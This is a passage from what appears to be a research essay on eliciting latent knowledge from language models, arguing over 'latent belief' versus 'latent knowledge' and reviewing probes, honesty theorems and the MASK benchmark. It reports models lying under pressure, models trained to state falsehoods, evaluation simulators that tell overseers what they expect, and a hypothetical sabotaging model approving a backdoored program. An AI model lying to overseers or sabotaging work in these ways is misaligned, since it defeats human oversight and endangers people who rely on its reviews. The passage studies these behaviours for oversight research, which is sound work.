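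Three probes worked better, each separating one class of statement (true, false or "neither") from the other two. Combining them into one classifier improved the results. The directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, which they would have been if truth and falsehood were opposite ends of one line.

The difference between a false belief and no belief matters when interpreting a model's mistakes. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model whose training data never mentioned Bissau has no belief about the statement, even though a two-way probe will still label it true or false.

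However, the third class may not capture ignorance, because all of its examples contain invented words. A probe could pick them out by their strange names, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say that their method needs testing on more natural cases. Herrmann and Levinstein mention a good candidate, "There are an even number of stars in the Milky Way." Every word is familiar, but no model could have good grounds for an opinion, so a probe that reads credence should give a probability of about 0.5. But a score of 0.5 could also mean that the probe cannot read the model's state, rather than that the model is undecided.

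### One belief behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) approach the question through a model's outputs. They take up interpretationism, the view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them.

They asked about three kinds of case: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a certain player is the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment will have the higher average result. For each kind, they gave every model 16 separate prompts about each of 500 cases. One prompt asked for a probability as a number, two asked for rougher judgments of probability, and 13 asked for decisions, such as whether to test the patient. Some of the decisions were bets, and others specified how bad each kind of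 error would be.

Smolin and Wilder then supposed that a single number z between 0 and 1, the latent belief, lies behind all 16 answers to a case. For a yes-or-no decision j, the chance that the model says yes is given by

$$\log \frac{P(\text{yes})}{1 - P(\text{yes})} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \log \frac{z}{1 - z}.$$

For a given prompt, α and β are the same in every case. Together they set how high z must be before yes becomes more likely than no, and β sets how sharply the answer changes around that point. For example, a bet that wins two points if the patient has the disease and loses one if not is worth accepting when the probability of disease is above one third. With β = 2 and α = log 4, the model is equally likely to accept or refuse at z = 1/3. If z is 0.6, the odds of accepting are 4 × 1.5² = 9 to 1, so it accepts 90 percent of the time. If z is 0.2, the odds are 4 × 0.25² = 0.25 to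 1, so it accepts 20 percent of the time.

After fitting α and β on some of the cases, the researchers took new cases, inferred z from some of the answers and predicted the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95 percent of the time. Adding a second latent number did not detectably improve the predictions. Weaker models were much less predictable. They often acted only at a higher probability when the prompt described the decision as a bet, an effect that largely disappeared in the strongest models.

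A researcher may not need all 16 answers. Smolin and Wilder compared predictions based only on the stated probability with predictions based on all the other answers, and calculated

$$\frac{c_{\text{stated probability}} - 0.5}{c_{\text{all other answers}} - 0.5},$$

where c is the share of pairs ranked correctly and 0.5 is chance. If c were 0.91 for the stated probability and 0.95 for all the other answers, the ratio would be 0.41/0.45, or about 91 percent. For the best models, the actual ratio was over 90 percent. When such a model states a probability, the number is a good guide to how it will act in these tasks.

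Inferring z does not require correct answers. If a model was sure that a healthy patient had kidney disease, it would state a high probability, order the test and accept the bet, so z would be high. The method therefore measures belief in the non-factive sense, relying on coherence and a behavioral version of use. It would also work on the model whose developers filled its training data with falsehoods.

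Smolin and Wilder say that a skeptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. Their tests do not show which internal state, if any, produces the answers. The tests also cover only single decisions about yes-or-no questions, and a model might be less consistent over a long task.

### Answers that form after the question

Another difficulty with inferring a belief from later answers is what Shkolnikov (2026) calls "deferred commitment" in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*. For example, a user tells a model to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". Some turns later, the user asks for the number, and the model says 7. The model may have chosen 7 only when asked, so its answer doesn't show that it had chosen the number at the start.

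Suppose the model always picks its most probable token until the final question, then picks at random according to the probabilities. Every repetition of the game is identical up to that point, but the final answer may be 7 in one and 3 in another. The model cannot have chosen different numbers earlier, because its earlier states were the same. Even if it always answered 7, the question would have changed its state before it answered, so the answer alone would not prove that it had chosen 7 earlier.

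Shkolnikov directs this objection at a different study, in which Luo and colleagues treated a model's later answers about a secret concept as its earlier belief. The objection applies only partly to Smolin and Wilder. Nothing in the number game changes between runs to favor a different secret number, whereas the patient's records are in the prompt from the start. The model's answers to different prompts about the same patient fit a single probability, so it has at least a stable tendency to judge the patient in a certain way. Many human beliefs are tendencies of this kind. For example, most people believe that 4,317 is greater than 4,299, even though they have never considered it.

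A stable tendency does not show what the model took to be true at an earlier moment. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Much of the final judgment had therefore formed during the reasoning, so a researcher who asked afterward would learn what the model had come to believe, not what it believed at the start.

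This makes it hard to show that a model gave a false answer while believing the true one. If the model corrects itself when asked again, it may have had the right answer all along or worked it out only after the second question. Shkolnikov accepts that activations can provide better evidence, since researchers can record them before asking the second question.

### Whose belief a probe has found

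Even a state that meets all four standards fairly well may represent someone else's belief. Derek Shiller has raised this problem for attempts to elicit latent knowledge. The AI that guards the diamond might track what a thief or a security guard thinks is happening, and what other advanced AI systems would conclude from the same sensors. Some of these observers might agree with the AI in every case people can check. A reporter trained on those cases could learn to pass on an observer's belief, much as the human simulator passes on a person's.

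Language models represent other points of view. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) used short stories in which a character may be mistaken about what has happened. Linear probes on Mistral-7B could decode both what the character believes and what an all-seeing observer would believe, though they generally did better on the observer's beliefs.

Accuracy, coherence and uniformity do little to solve Shiller's problem, because a well-informed observer's beliefs have all three properties. The model uses both its own beliefs and its representation of the guard's beliefs, but for different purposes. If researchers change its representation of the guard's belief from "the diamond is safe" to "the diamond is gone", the model should predict that the guard will raise the alarm. If they change the model's own belief in the same way, it should start looking for the diamond.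 The standard of use can distinguish these two states only if researchers know what the model does with each. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that they lack a good overall picture of how any language model produces its output.

Researchers have tried to build test cases in which they know what the model believes. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to say the opposite of what they believe, and checked their beliefs by reading the reasoning the models wrote before answering. Detectors that used activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that lied because of a prompt. A judge that read this reasoning was right about 82 percent of the time, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that appeared in it. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

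The Sydney model shows how selecting a state for its accuracy can pick out the wrong one. Suppose the model also represents the opinions of a travel writer who is right about nearly every capital, but thinks the writer is wrong about Australia's. A probe trained on correct labels might find the writer's opinions, since they match the labels better than the model's own. The probe would then select Canberra, and a researcher might conclude that the model knows the capital, even though it still books a flight to Sydney when it has to get someone to Parliament.

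## How the choice of reading changes honesty and oversight

People who rely on a model's answers may want to know whether the model says what it believes and whether what it says is true. Recovering the model's latent beliefs helps them judge its honesty, but it helps them judge the truth of its answers only if those beliefs are correct. Friedl and colleagues, who define ELK in terms of beliefs, give a mathematical answer to the question of when a model's beliefs are certain to be correct.

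### The environment and the agent's model of it

Their framework describes an environment with a diagram like the Bayes nets from the second section, with added variables for the agent's decision (here, its answer to a question) and the reward it receives. The diagram has two versions. The objective model, M*, describes how the environment really works, and the subjective model, Mᴬ, describes how the agent believes it works.

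Suppose someone asks for the value of a variable Y, such as whether a program is safe, and the agent answers y. The answer is truthful if Y really has the value y. It is honest if, given what the agent observes, its subjective model makes no other answer more probable:

$$\Pr_{M^A}(Y = y \mid \text{observations}) \;\ge\; \Pr_{M^A}(Y = \hat{y} \mid \text{observations}) \quad \text{for every possible answer } \hat{y}.$$

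An agent can always be honest, because it only has to report its own best guess, but it may lack the information or ability to be truthful.

This is a lenient standard when there are more than two possible answers. If an agent gives sunshine a probability of 0.4, and rain and fog 0.3 each, "The sun is shining" is an honest answer even though the agent considers it more likely false than true. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that a question could ask for a credence instead, and that their definition would then have to change. The problem mostly disappears with yes-or-no questions, because the more likely answer always has a probability of at least one half.

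For simplicity, the comparison assumes that the objective and subjective models contain the same variables. This excludes cases like the flu and miasma, where the AI and its questioners describe the world in different terms. The comparison also assumes that the agent is never wrong about what it observes, though it may draw the wrong conclusion from its observations.

### Two referees

In one of Friedl and colleagues' examples, a football referee relies on reports from the linesmen to rule whether a player is offside. The linesmen are right 99 percent of the time, and the referee trusts them. This time they wrongly report that the player is offside, and the referee rules accordingly. His ruling is honest but not truthful. His model of the situation was accurate, and nobody in his position could have done better.

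Another referee believes his linesmen have taken bribes and slant their reports to favour the team they want to win. In fact their reports are always correct. When a player scores from an onside position and the linesmen say so, the referee discounts their report and rules the goal offside. He is also honest. He has all the information he needs, but his false theory about the linesmen keeps him from using it.

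The suspicious referee's subjective model lacks the objective model's arrow from the player's position to the linesmen's report. If, for example, he gave "offside" a probability of 0.6 before the report, he would still give it 0.6 afterward. With an accurate model, he would have lowered it to zero.

Suppose two referees sincerely rule a player offside when the player was not. One trusted linesmen who were mistaken, and the other disbelieved linesmen who are always right. On the factive reading, neither referee knew that the player was offside, because it wasn't true. On the non-factive reading, each had a latent belief that the player was offside and reported it accurately. A perfect lie detector would clear both referees, even though both rulings were wrong. The first referee needs better linesmen, while the second needs a reason to believe the ones he has.

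### When honest answers are also true

Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, an answer from an agent with enough information and capability is honest exactly when it is truthful. Each referee lacks either the information or the capability.

The information condition requires the agent to be "in a position to correctly guess" Y. Whatever the agent observes, one value of Y must be the most likely under the objective model, and that value must almost always be the true one. Friedl and colleagues show that this is equivalent to the observations giving the true answer a probability of 1 in the objective model, which is stricter than the word "guess" suggests. Even linesmen who are right 99.99 percent of the time would not provide enough information.

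The capability condition limits an agent's regret, which is the expected reward it loses by not following the best possible policy. The agent must keep its regret below some bound both in its usual environment and under a wide range of changes to it, such as linesmen who start or stop taking bribes. Richens and Everitt proved earlier that an agent that meets this condition must have learned a nearly correct model of its environment. The suspicious referee fails this condition because he would make many bad rulings whenever his linesmen were reliable.

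The proof combines the two conditions. If the agent's regret is at most δ, the probabilities it assigns differ from the objective ones by at most roughly Cδ, where C is a constant that depends on the environment. The objective model gives the true answer a probability of 1, so

$$\Pr_{M^A}(\text{true answer} \mid \text{observations}) \;\ge\; 1 - C\delta.$$

If Cδ is below one half, the agent assigns the true answer a probability above one half, so the true answer must be its best guess. If C were 5, a regret of 0.08 would mean that the true answer had a probability of at least 0.6, while a regret of 0.2 would not guarantee it any probability. The agent therefore does not need a perfect model or complete certainty for its best guess to be correct.

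For questions that meet these conditions, the choice of reading hardly matters, because everything the agent would honestly report is true. A method that recovers the agent's beliefs therefore also recovers correct answers.

The theorem has several further restrictions:

- It holds for "almost all" environments of the right type, so there can be exceptions.
- The agent makes one decision and has one measure of reward.
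- The best policy must vary with the environment, since otherwise an agent could do well without learning how the environment works.
- The agent's decision must not affect anything else on which its reward depends. This suits a system that only answers questions and receives a grade for each answer. It does not suit an agent that writes code and earns its reward from what happens when people run it.

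The theorem also shows only that a capability threshold exists, not how high it is for any real model. Developers could test an agent under only a few of the changes it would have to handle. So the result is a reason to expect errors like the suspicious referee's to become rarer as models improve, but errors like the trusting referee's will remain wherever the evidence is noisy.

Rewarding correct answers can encourage honesty even in an agent that makes mistakes. Suppose an infallible video review checks every ruling after the match, and the league pays the referee for each correct one. The trusting referee earns the most by always reporting his best guess, which is whatever his linesmen tell him, even though he will sometimes be wrong. But developers rarely have an infallible check.

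### Why correct feedback cannot guarantee honesty

Suppose developers train a model to judge whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer, all of which are accurate. After training, the model examines code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice. It may report whether the code is correct or, like the human simulator, what the engineer would say about it, since either kind of answer would have matched every label in training. Friedl and colleagues call a model that predicts its evaluator an evaluation simulator, because the evaluator need not be a person.

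Their impossibility theorem assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. It also assumes that the training method does not favor any agent over others that also perform optimally in training. Such a method may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. Correct feedback on a model's answers therefore cannot by itself guarantee that the model will be honest where its evaluator would be wrong.

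The theorem does not establish how likely this failure is, and training might produce honest agents more often than dishonest ones. It also does not rule out training methods that favor honest agents based on something other than their answers. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods, which examine a model's internals, to provide feedback. A probe used this way would have to detect what the model believes, or the training would reward something other than honesty.

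The outlook is worse if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, because every agent that performs optimally is then an evaluation simulator. For example, if the engineer always overlooks a certain memory error, a model can earn full marks only by saying that code with that error is correct. Unpredictable mistakes need not have this effect, because the agent cannot exploit them.

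The evaluation simulator in these examples believes that the code is flawed but says that it is fine, so access to its beliefs would solve the problem. If the model itself had missed the flaw, that access would reveal only the same mistake.

### Eight combinations of fact, belief and statement

Suppose a model reviews a program and says whether it is safe to run. The program may be safe or unsafe, and the model may believe either and say either. The table covers cases where the model means its answer to be accepted as true, so any answer that contradicts its belief is a lie.

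| Program | Model believes | Model says | Truthful? | Honest? | Should a lie detector flag it? | What the overseer needs to catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | "Safe" | Yes | Yes | No | Nothing |
| Safe | Safe | "Unsafe" | No | No | Yes | The lie |
| Safe | Unsafe | "Safe" | Yes | No | Yes | The lie |
| Safe | Unsafe | "Unsafe" | No | Yes | No | A false alarm, if rejecting good code is costly |
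| Unsafe | Safe | "Safe" | No | Yes | No | The unsafe program |
| Unsafe | Safe | "Unsafe" | Yes | No | Yes | The lie |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | "Safe" | No | No | Yes | The lie and the unsafe program |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | "Unsafe" | Yes | Yes | No | Nothing |

The immediate danger is that someone runs an unsafe program because the model called it safe. A lie detector catches this only if the model is lying. If the model is sincerely wrong, even a perfect tool for reading its beliefs would report "safe". The overseer would then have two reassuring results, but the reading of the model's beliefs would add no evidence about the program.

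A detector of falsehoods would catch both dangerous cases, because it flags every false answer. But it would not distinguish sincere mistakes from lies. Developers who took every flag for a lie might then search for a deceptive tendency that the model does not have, when it needed better information about the code.

The falsehood detector would also miss lies that happen to be true. Suppose a model trained to sabotage a project finds a back door in a program, believes it works, and approves the program as safe. If the back door does not work, the program is safe and the model's answer is true, but an overseer would still want to know that the model approves programs it believes to be dangerous.

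Like the two probes in the example with 1,000 statements, the two detectors give different results only when the model's belief is wrong. The evidence that probes often follow a model's own errors therefore matters for oversight. A probe that follows these errors might be presented to an overseer as a detector of falsehoods because it performed well where the model's beliefs were correct. It would then classify the model's sincere mistakes as true, although the overseer was relying on it to catch them.

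Revealing a belief can even make the outcome worse. In one row, the program is unsafe, and the model believes it is safe but answers that it is unsafe. An overseer who trusted the belief over the answer would run the program. "Latent knowledge" in the factive sense could not mislead anyone this way, but nobody can tell from the model's belief alone whether it counts as knowledge in that sense.

### Measuring lies separately from mistakes

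*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests honesty and accuracy separately. MASK stands for "Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge", although the benchmark compares a model's statements with its beliefs, which may be false.

The full benchmark has 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public. Each is about a question with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020 (11.4 percent). A "pressure prompt" puts the model in a situation, such as drafting a press statement, where saying something false would serve some other aim. The model's answer is its statement, S.

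To find the model's belief, B, the researchers ask about the same claim three times in a neutral setting. For yes-or-no claims, they add two related questions. If the replies conflict, they record that the model has no belief. Another language model works out which answer each reply gives, and a program compares the results:

- The model lies if S differs from B.
- The model is accurate if B matches the truth.

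Suppose the poverty rate is 11.4 percent, and a model gives that figure when asked neutrally but says 5 percent under pressure. It lied under pressure, but it still counts as accurate, because accuracy here concerns what the model believes, and its neutral answer is taken as its belief. A model that says 15 percent both times is honest but inaccurate.

The results for four of the models show how far the two measures can diverge:

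| Model | Honest | Lied | Evasive or no belief | Accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 82.2% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 78.6% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 72.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 23.0% |

Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training compute (rank correlation 0.87), while honesty fell (correlation −0.60). A test that measured only accuracy would have made the larger models look more trustworthy.

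The honesty score in that correlation is the share of examples on which a model does not lie. It can overstate a weak model's honesty, because a model with no consistent belief cannot contradict it. Llama 3.2 1B scored 86.9 percent, the best result in the paper, but had the smallest share of honest answers. *Smarter Models Lie Less* criticizes the score for this reason and because it rewards evasion. When Ren and colleagues excluded examples on which a model had no belief, the negative correlation weakened but did not disappear.

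MASK's measure of belief is reasonable but imperfect. The automated verdicts matched human labels on 86.4 percent of 150 examples. When the researchers asked GPT-4o afterward whether it had lied, in a way meant to remove the pressure, its replies matched the benchmark's verdict 83.6 percent of the time. But the neutral questions come in separate conversations, so they might miss a change in belief caused by the pressure prompt. Shapira and colleagues argue that a user's claims do change what a model believes. Ren and colleagues try to prevent this by excluding prompts that offer new evidence. For 274 of the public examples, though, the prompt supplies the relevant fact. According to *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, the benchmark assumes that the model believes it.

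The original results cover models from early 2025 and before, and many newer ones lie less. On Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 private examples, the best honesty scores are about 96 percent, compared with about 72 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. "Smarter Models Lie Less" finds that models with higher honesty scores also tended to do better on general tests of ability, with a correlation of 0.52 for one reasoning test. The replication project tested seven newer models and found that most still followed the old downward trend, but two were far more honest than it predicted, so ability alone does not determine how honest a model is.

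A newer model can also be less honest than its predecessors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. It more often follows instructions to assert claims it knows to be false, if it judges them fairly harmless. Anthropic also reports that the model declines to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5, and so gives more correct answers and more incorrect ones. A single "truthfulness" score would not distinguish between these two changes.

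The choice of reading also affects what counts as a lie. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) defines lying as "knowingly making false statements intended to be received as true", and measures it with MASK. Taken literally, this definition requires the statement to be false, so it covers only two of the four dishonest rows in the table. MASK compares the statement with the model's belief, so it covers all four. The model that approved the program with the broken back door would have lied under MASK but not under xAI's definition.

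MASK counts only explicit falsehoods, so neither version covers a model that notices a flaw and does not mention it. A low rate of lying also does not measure sincere errors. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* reports that xAI had set a limit of 50 percent for dishonesty, but that its coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, scored 71.9 percent. xAI replied that the result was not a serious concern for a model meant for coding. Even a score of zero would not have shown that the model noticed the flaws in the code it was working on.

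Comparing a model's statement with its belief doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so it could in principle detect lies about code that no engineer can check. Measuring accuracy does require the correct answer, so an overseer needs evidence from outside the model to catch one that sincerely but mistakenly calls such code safe. That evidence could come, for example, from running the program in isolation or from a second reviewer that makes different mistakes.

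## Whether "latent belief" would be the more accurate term

A report that a tool has recovered a model's "latent knowledge that the program is safe" implies, on the factive reading, that the program is safe, even if the tool reads only what the model believes. The argument for saying "latent belief" instead runs as follows:

1. Knowledge requires truth: if a model knows that p, then p is true.
2. The internal states that elicitation methods aim to recover can be false.
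3. A term for those states should not imply that they are true.
4. So researchers should not call those states knowledge.
5. Belief is the non-factive state that fits them.

If all of this is right, "latent belief" is the more accurate term. Each step is open to objection, and some objections limit where the conclusion applies.

### A technical sense of "knowledge"

A researcher could accept that knowledge ordinarily requires truth but reply that "latent knowledge" is a technical term. In physics, for example, a person holding a heavy box motionless does no work on it, and this isn't considered a misuse of the word "work". Computer scientists have called false entries "knowledge" since at least Newell's time, so alignment researchers could also use the word this way.

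Physicists can use "work" in this way because they all calculate it by the same formula, but "latent knowledge" has no shared definition. Burns and colleagues were looking for what a model takes to be true, while Park and colleagues define latent knowledge in terms of the correct answer. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal use two terms in the abstract of *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*. They write that contrast-consistent search reveals "latent beliefs", and two sentences later they say that a version of the same method measures "latent knowledge".

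Readers who aren't given a definition will assume the ordinary meaning of "knowledge". Suzgun and colleagues think the most reasonable reading of "know" in the present tense is the factive one, unless the context supports another. They point out that apparent exceptions, such as someone saying "I know I opened the door" when they hadn't, depend heavily on context.

Christiano and colleagues did not define knowledge because, they argued, every proposal so far failed in cases where the AI clearly knew the answer. In their view, reaching a proposal for which people could debate what the AI "really knew" would already be significant progress. This was reasonable for thought experiments, in which the writer decides what the predictor has worked out. In experiments on real models, nobody can decide this in advance, and researchers often disagree about it.

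The premise would also be in trouble if philosophers had a good definition of knowledge that did without truth. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro and colleagues, 2024) compares five definitions and adapts them to language models. On these definitions, knowledge is:

- true belief
- justified true belief
- a basic state that nobody can break down into belief plus further conditions
- belief that comes from intellectual virtue, such as care with evidence
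- belief that leads to correct predictions

Both the definition of knowledge as true belief and the definition as justified true belief require truth. Philosophers who treat knowledge as a basic state usually require it too, but this requirement is easy to overlook in work on language models. If a researcher looks for a store of known facts inside the Sydney model, the entry for Australia may look just like the entry for France, and the store would then contain whatever the model believes, true or false.

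The non-factive usage has more support if successful prediction is enough for knowledge. Some false beliefs would then count as knowledge, since astronomers who placed the Earth at the center of the universe could still predict eclipses. But this standard gives little reason to credit the Sydney model with knowledge, because its belief leads to wrong predictions about where Parliament will receive a letter.

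Fierro and colleagues also surveyed about 100 philosophers and computer scientists about these definitions. They asked whether language models have knowledge now and, separately, whether they could have it in theory. They also asked whether knowledge should be defined differently for non-humans, and respondents could answer that non-humans cannot have knowledge at all.

Answers to such questions cannot settle which term is better. A respondent might deny that current models have knowledge because the models lack justification or because they have no beliefs, and in the second case "latent belief" would be no improvement.

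### Systems that are usually right

Elicitation matters most for AI systems that understand their surroundings better than people do. In one of Friedl and colleagues' examples, a drone shares its camera images and laser measurements with a person who cannot interpret the measurements, so the drone may have much better guesses about the shape and distance of nearby objects. If such a system is nearly always right, "knowledge" seems a fair word for what it has worked out. Under the conditions of the theorem in the previous section, a capable agent's best guesses are always true.

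However, the argument requires only that the states can be false, and the theorem's conditions fail when the evidence is noisy. Suppose a well-calibrated system answers 1,000 questions and gives each answer a probability of 0.95. About 50 will be wrong. If people cannot check the answers, they cannot tell which ones are wrong, so they cannot reserve the word "knowledge" for the roughly 950 correct ones.

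"Believes" sounds more doubtful than "knows", so a guard who is told "The system believes that the diamond is gone" might ignore the warning even if such warnings are right 95 percent of the time. A researcher can avoid this by reporting the system's record along with the belief: "The system believes that the diamond is gone, and it has been right in 95 percent of similar cases." The guard then learns how far to trust the warning, which he could not learn from the word "knows" alone.

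### The name of the problem and the report of a result

The name "eliciting latent knowledge" does not have to fit every case, because it may refer to the goal of getting facts that people lack. A search and rescue team is likewise named for its goal, even though it sometimes rescues nobody. Renaming the problem would also make years of earlier work harder to find.

This is a good reason to keep the problem's name. Friedl and colleagues use it in their title but define the problem as getting a system to report its beliefs honestly, so the title should not mislead anyone who reads the definition. The name alone does not imply that any particular statement is true.

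A report of a result often implies that what the model is said to know is true. For example, "The probe recovered the model's latent knowledge that Sydney is the capital" implies that Sydney is the capital. The argument for "latent belief" is therefore stronger for descriptions of what a method found than for the name of the research area.

### Studies that count only correct answers

Some researchers never apply "latent knowledge" to a falsehood, because they count only correct answers. Gekhman and colleagues measure how often a model ranks correct answers above wrong ones. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) uses a simpler measure. It asks Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the identifiers of terms in two biomedical catalogs, draws 50 answers for each term, and counts the model as having latent knowledge of a term if at least one answer is correct.

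The argument does not apply to such studies as it stands, since the states they count cannot be false. But truth is only one of the things that knowledge requires. Suppose that the model gives the correct identifier with a probability of 0.02 and one particular wrong identifier with a probability of 0.9. The chance that at least one of 50 answers is correct is

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64.$$

So the model would probably count as having latent knowledge of this term, even though it gives the same wrong answer nine times out of ten. Still, a long identifier is hard to produce by chance, so a correct answer suggests that the model has learned something about the term. The study treats the measure as a sign of how strongly the model represents the fact, and separates terms by whether more or less than 10 percent of the answers were correct. But a single correct answer does not show that the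 model takes that identifier to be correct.

A correct belief can also come from a poor method. The model described earlier, which always takes a country's largest city to be its capital, is right about Paris and wrong about Sydney, but it reaches both answers in the same way. A researcher who compares its answers with an atlas would say that it knows the capital of France but not the capital of Australia. Philosophers who think that knowledge requires a reliable method would say that it doesn't know the capital of France either if the rule fails too often.

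Justification is harder to assess than truth. *From Evidence to Belief* reports that models answered with high confidence when the evidence in the prompt fit the question and with low confidence when it was irrelevant. This is some sign that their confidence depends on reasons. For a fact learned in training, though, researchers would need to find out which documents the model learned it from and whether those documents were good evidence.

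An internal state can stop being knowledge without any change to the model. A model trained in early 2022 would have stored Elizabeth II as the British monarch. When she died on September 8, 2022, the model lost this piece of latent knowledge on the factive reading, though its weights and its latent belief stayed the same. Because knowledge depends partly on events outside the model, researchers who study a model's internals have a reason to prefer "belief" even when every answer they count is correct.

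### Does "belief" imply too much?

"Belief" may not be the right term even if "knowledge" is wrong. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, 2021) uses "belief" where related work used "knowledge", because it aims to study the beliefs *of* language models rather than the knowledge *in* them. A model may contain much that is knowledge to the people who use it, as an encyclopedia does. But if knowledge is justified true belief, it is harder to show that the model itself knows something than that it believes it.

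Hase and colleagues use "belief" in a broad sense from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argues that even thermostats have beliefs. In another of Dennett's examples, someone could call a raccoon's internal state a "registration" or a "data-structure" to avoid the word "belief", but would still predict the raccoon's behavior by reasoning about what it believes. Hase and colleagues add that a very strict definition would exclude many beliefs that people really hold, since people are not perfectly consistent either.

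Most readers will expect a belief to be fairly stable and to affect what the model does in many situations. The models that Hase and colleagues tested, with about 100 million parameters, mostly did not meet this expectation. They gave consistent answers to different wordings of the same question less than 70 percent of the time, and editing one answer also changed unrelated ones. Hase and colleagues concluded that these models had "belief-like qualities" only to a limited extent.

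Those models were tiny by today's standards, and the evidence for larger ones is better. Ren and colleagues found that larger models more often passed their checks for consistent beliefs, although they note that attributing beliefs to models remains controversial. Smolin and Wilder tested whether a belief inferred from some of a model's answers would predict its decisions in a subject area they had not used to fit their equations. The predictions accounted for roughly 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the most capable models' decisions, but were much less accurate for weaker models. "Belief" may therefore suit one model and not another, even if researchers use the same method on both.

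Stability is a problem for stronger models too. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) uses a definition of belief close to Dennett's, but warns that models' beliefs are less stable and far more dependent on context than those of people or animals.

Yang and Jia wrote "internal belief" where earlier studies of similar probes had written "truthfulness", to separate a model's own judgment from the facts. But that judgment could differ between conversations, as it did for Hillary Clinton's birthplace, so it makes little sense to ask for a model's one latent belief about where she was born. A researcher has to say when the model had the belief and in what context. Smolin and Wilder point out that it may also be unclear whether the belief belongs to the model in general, the model in a single conversation, or a character the model plays.

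Shiller's *Two challenges for ELK* raises the problem of telling a system's beliefs from its representations of other people's beliefs. It also points out that an AI system might consist of several specialized parts, each with its own opinions, and that what the system thinks might depend on all of them together. A reporter could learn to pass on the opinions of a single part because that part usually agreed with the whole during training. Shiller compares this to finding out what the US Senate thinks by asking one senator whose vote tends to decide the outcome. That senator's answers may be right for years and then stop being right after an election.

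These are good reasons to be careful with "belief", but they do not support going back to "knowledge". On the traditional analysis, knowing something requires believing it, so anyone who doubts that a model has beliefs has at least as much reason to doubt that it has knowledge.

There is a case for a weaker word than "belief" when a researcher has shown only that a probe can read something from a model. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) treats beliefs as representations in a model's latent space that emerge in response to an input. That definition alone would include a number that registers whether "positive" goes with "Banana". The four standards of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use are meant to exclude such states. Herrmann and Levinstein stress that neither accuracy nor coherence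 is sufficient alone, so a probe's high score on one test does not yet justify the word "belief".

Researchers could also avoid words like "knowledge" and "belief". *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* considers detecting false outputs regardless of what the model believes, and calls this approach potentially promising in practice. But such a detector cannot distinguish lies from sincere mistakes, so researchers who need that distinction still need a word for what the model believes.

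So the argument shows that "latent knowledge" is inaccurate as a general term for what elicitation methods recover. Its last premise holds only where there is evidence that the model accepts what the method found.

### Comparing four terms

Two other candidates are "latent credence" and "latent information". *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation* (2025), which represents statements about what an agent believes or knows in a formal language, shows how credence, belief and knowledge can fit together. An agent believes a statement φ if it gives φ a high enough probability, and knows φ if, in addition, φ is true:

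$$\text{believes } \varphi: \ \Pr(\varphi) \ge \theta \qquad\qquad \text{knows } \varphi: \ \Pr(\varphi) \ge \theta \ \text{ and } \varphi \text{ is true.}$$

Here Pr(φ) is the agent's credence and θ is a threshold. If θ is 0.75 and the Sydney model has a credence of 0.9 that Sydney is the capital, the model believes this but does not know it, because it is false. These definitions leave out justification, so a confident lucky guess would count as knowledge.

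"Latent information" falls outside this scale because it could refer to any pattern in the activations from which someone could work out an answer, whether or not the model does.

The table below compares the terms on three cases. In the first column, a model has Canberra stored as the capital of Australia but agrees with a user who says it is Sydney. In the second, the Sydney model says what it believes. In the third, a researcher asks whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, and the model has no view.

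| Term | Hidden right answer | Sincere error | No view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent knowledge | Fits, unless the model is right by luck | Wrong, because it implies that Sydney is the capital | Wrong, even if a probe happens to give the right answer |
| Latent belief | Fits, but does not indicate that the answer is right | Fits | Wrong, because there is no belief to report |
| Latent credence | Fits, and adds how confident the model is | Fits, and adds how confident the model is | Misleading, because 0.5 can look like a considered judgment |
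| Latent information | Too weak, because it leaves out that the model accepts the answer | Misleading, because it suggests a fact and leaves out that the model accepts the error | Wrong for the stars, but right for a pattern that the model never uses |

"Latent knowledge" is the most informative of the four terms for the hidden right answer, because only it implies that the stored answer is correct. A researcher can use it in that case without misleading anyone if they have checked the answer and have evidence that the model believes it for good reasons. It is the worst term for the sincere error, because it misleads readers about both Australia and the model.

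"Latent information" is best for cases where a probe combines patterns that the model leaves separate. Both "latent belief" and "latent knowledge" would be wrong for the probe that found Canberra this way, even though its answer was correct. But for the Sydney model's mistake, "latent information that Sydney is the capital" has much the same fault as "latent knowledge", because some philosophers hold that false information is not information, and ordinary readers also tend to assume that information is correct.

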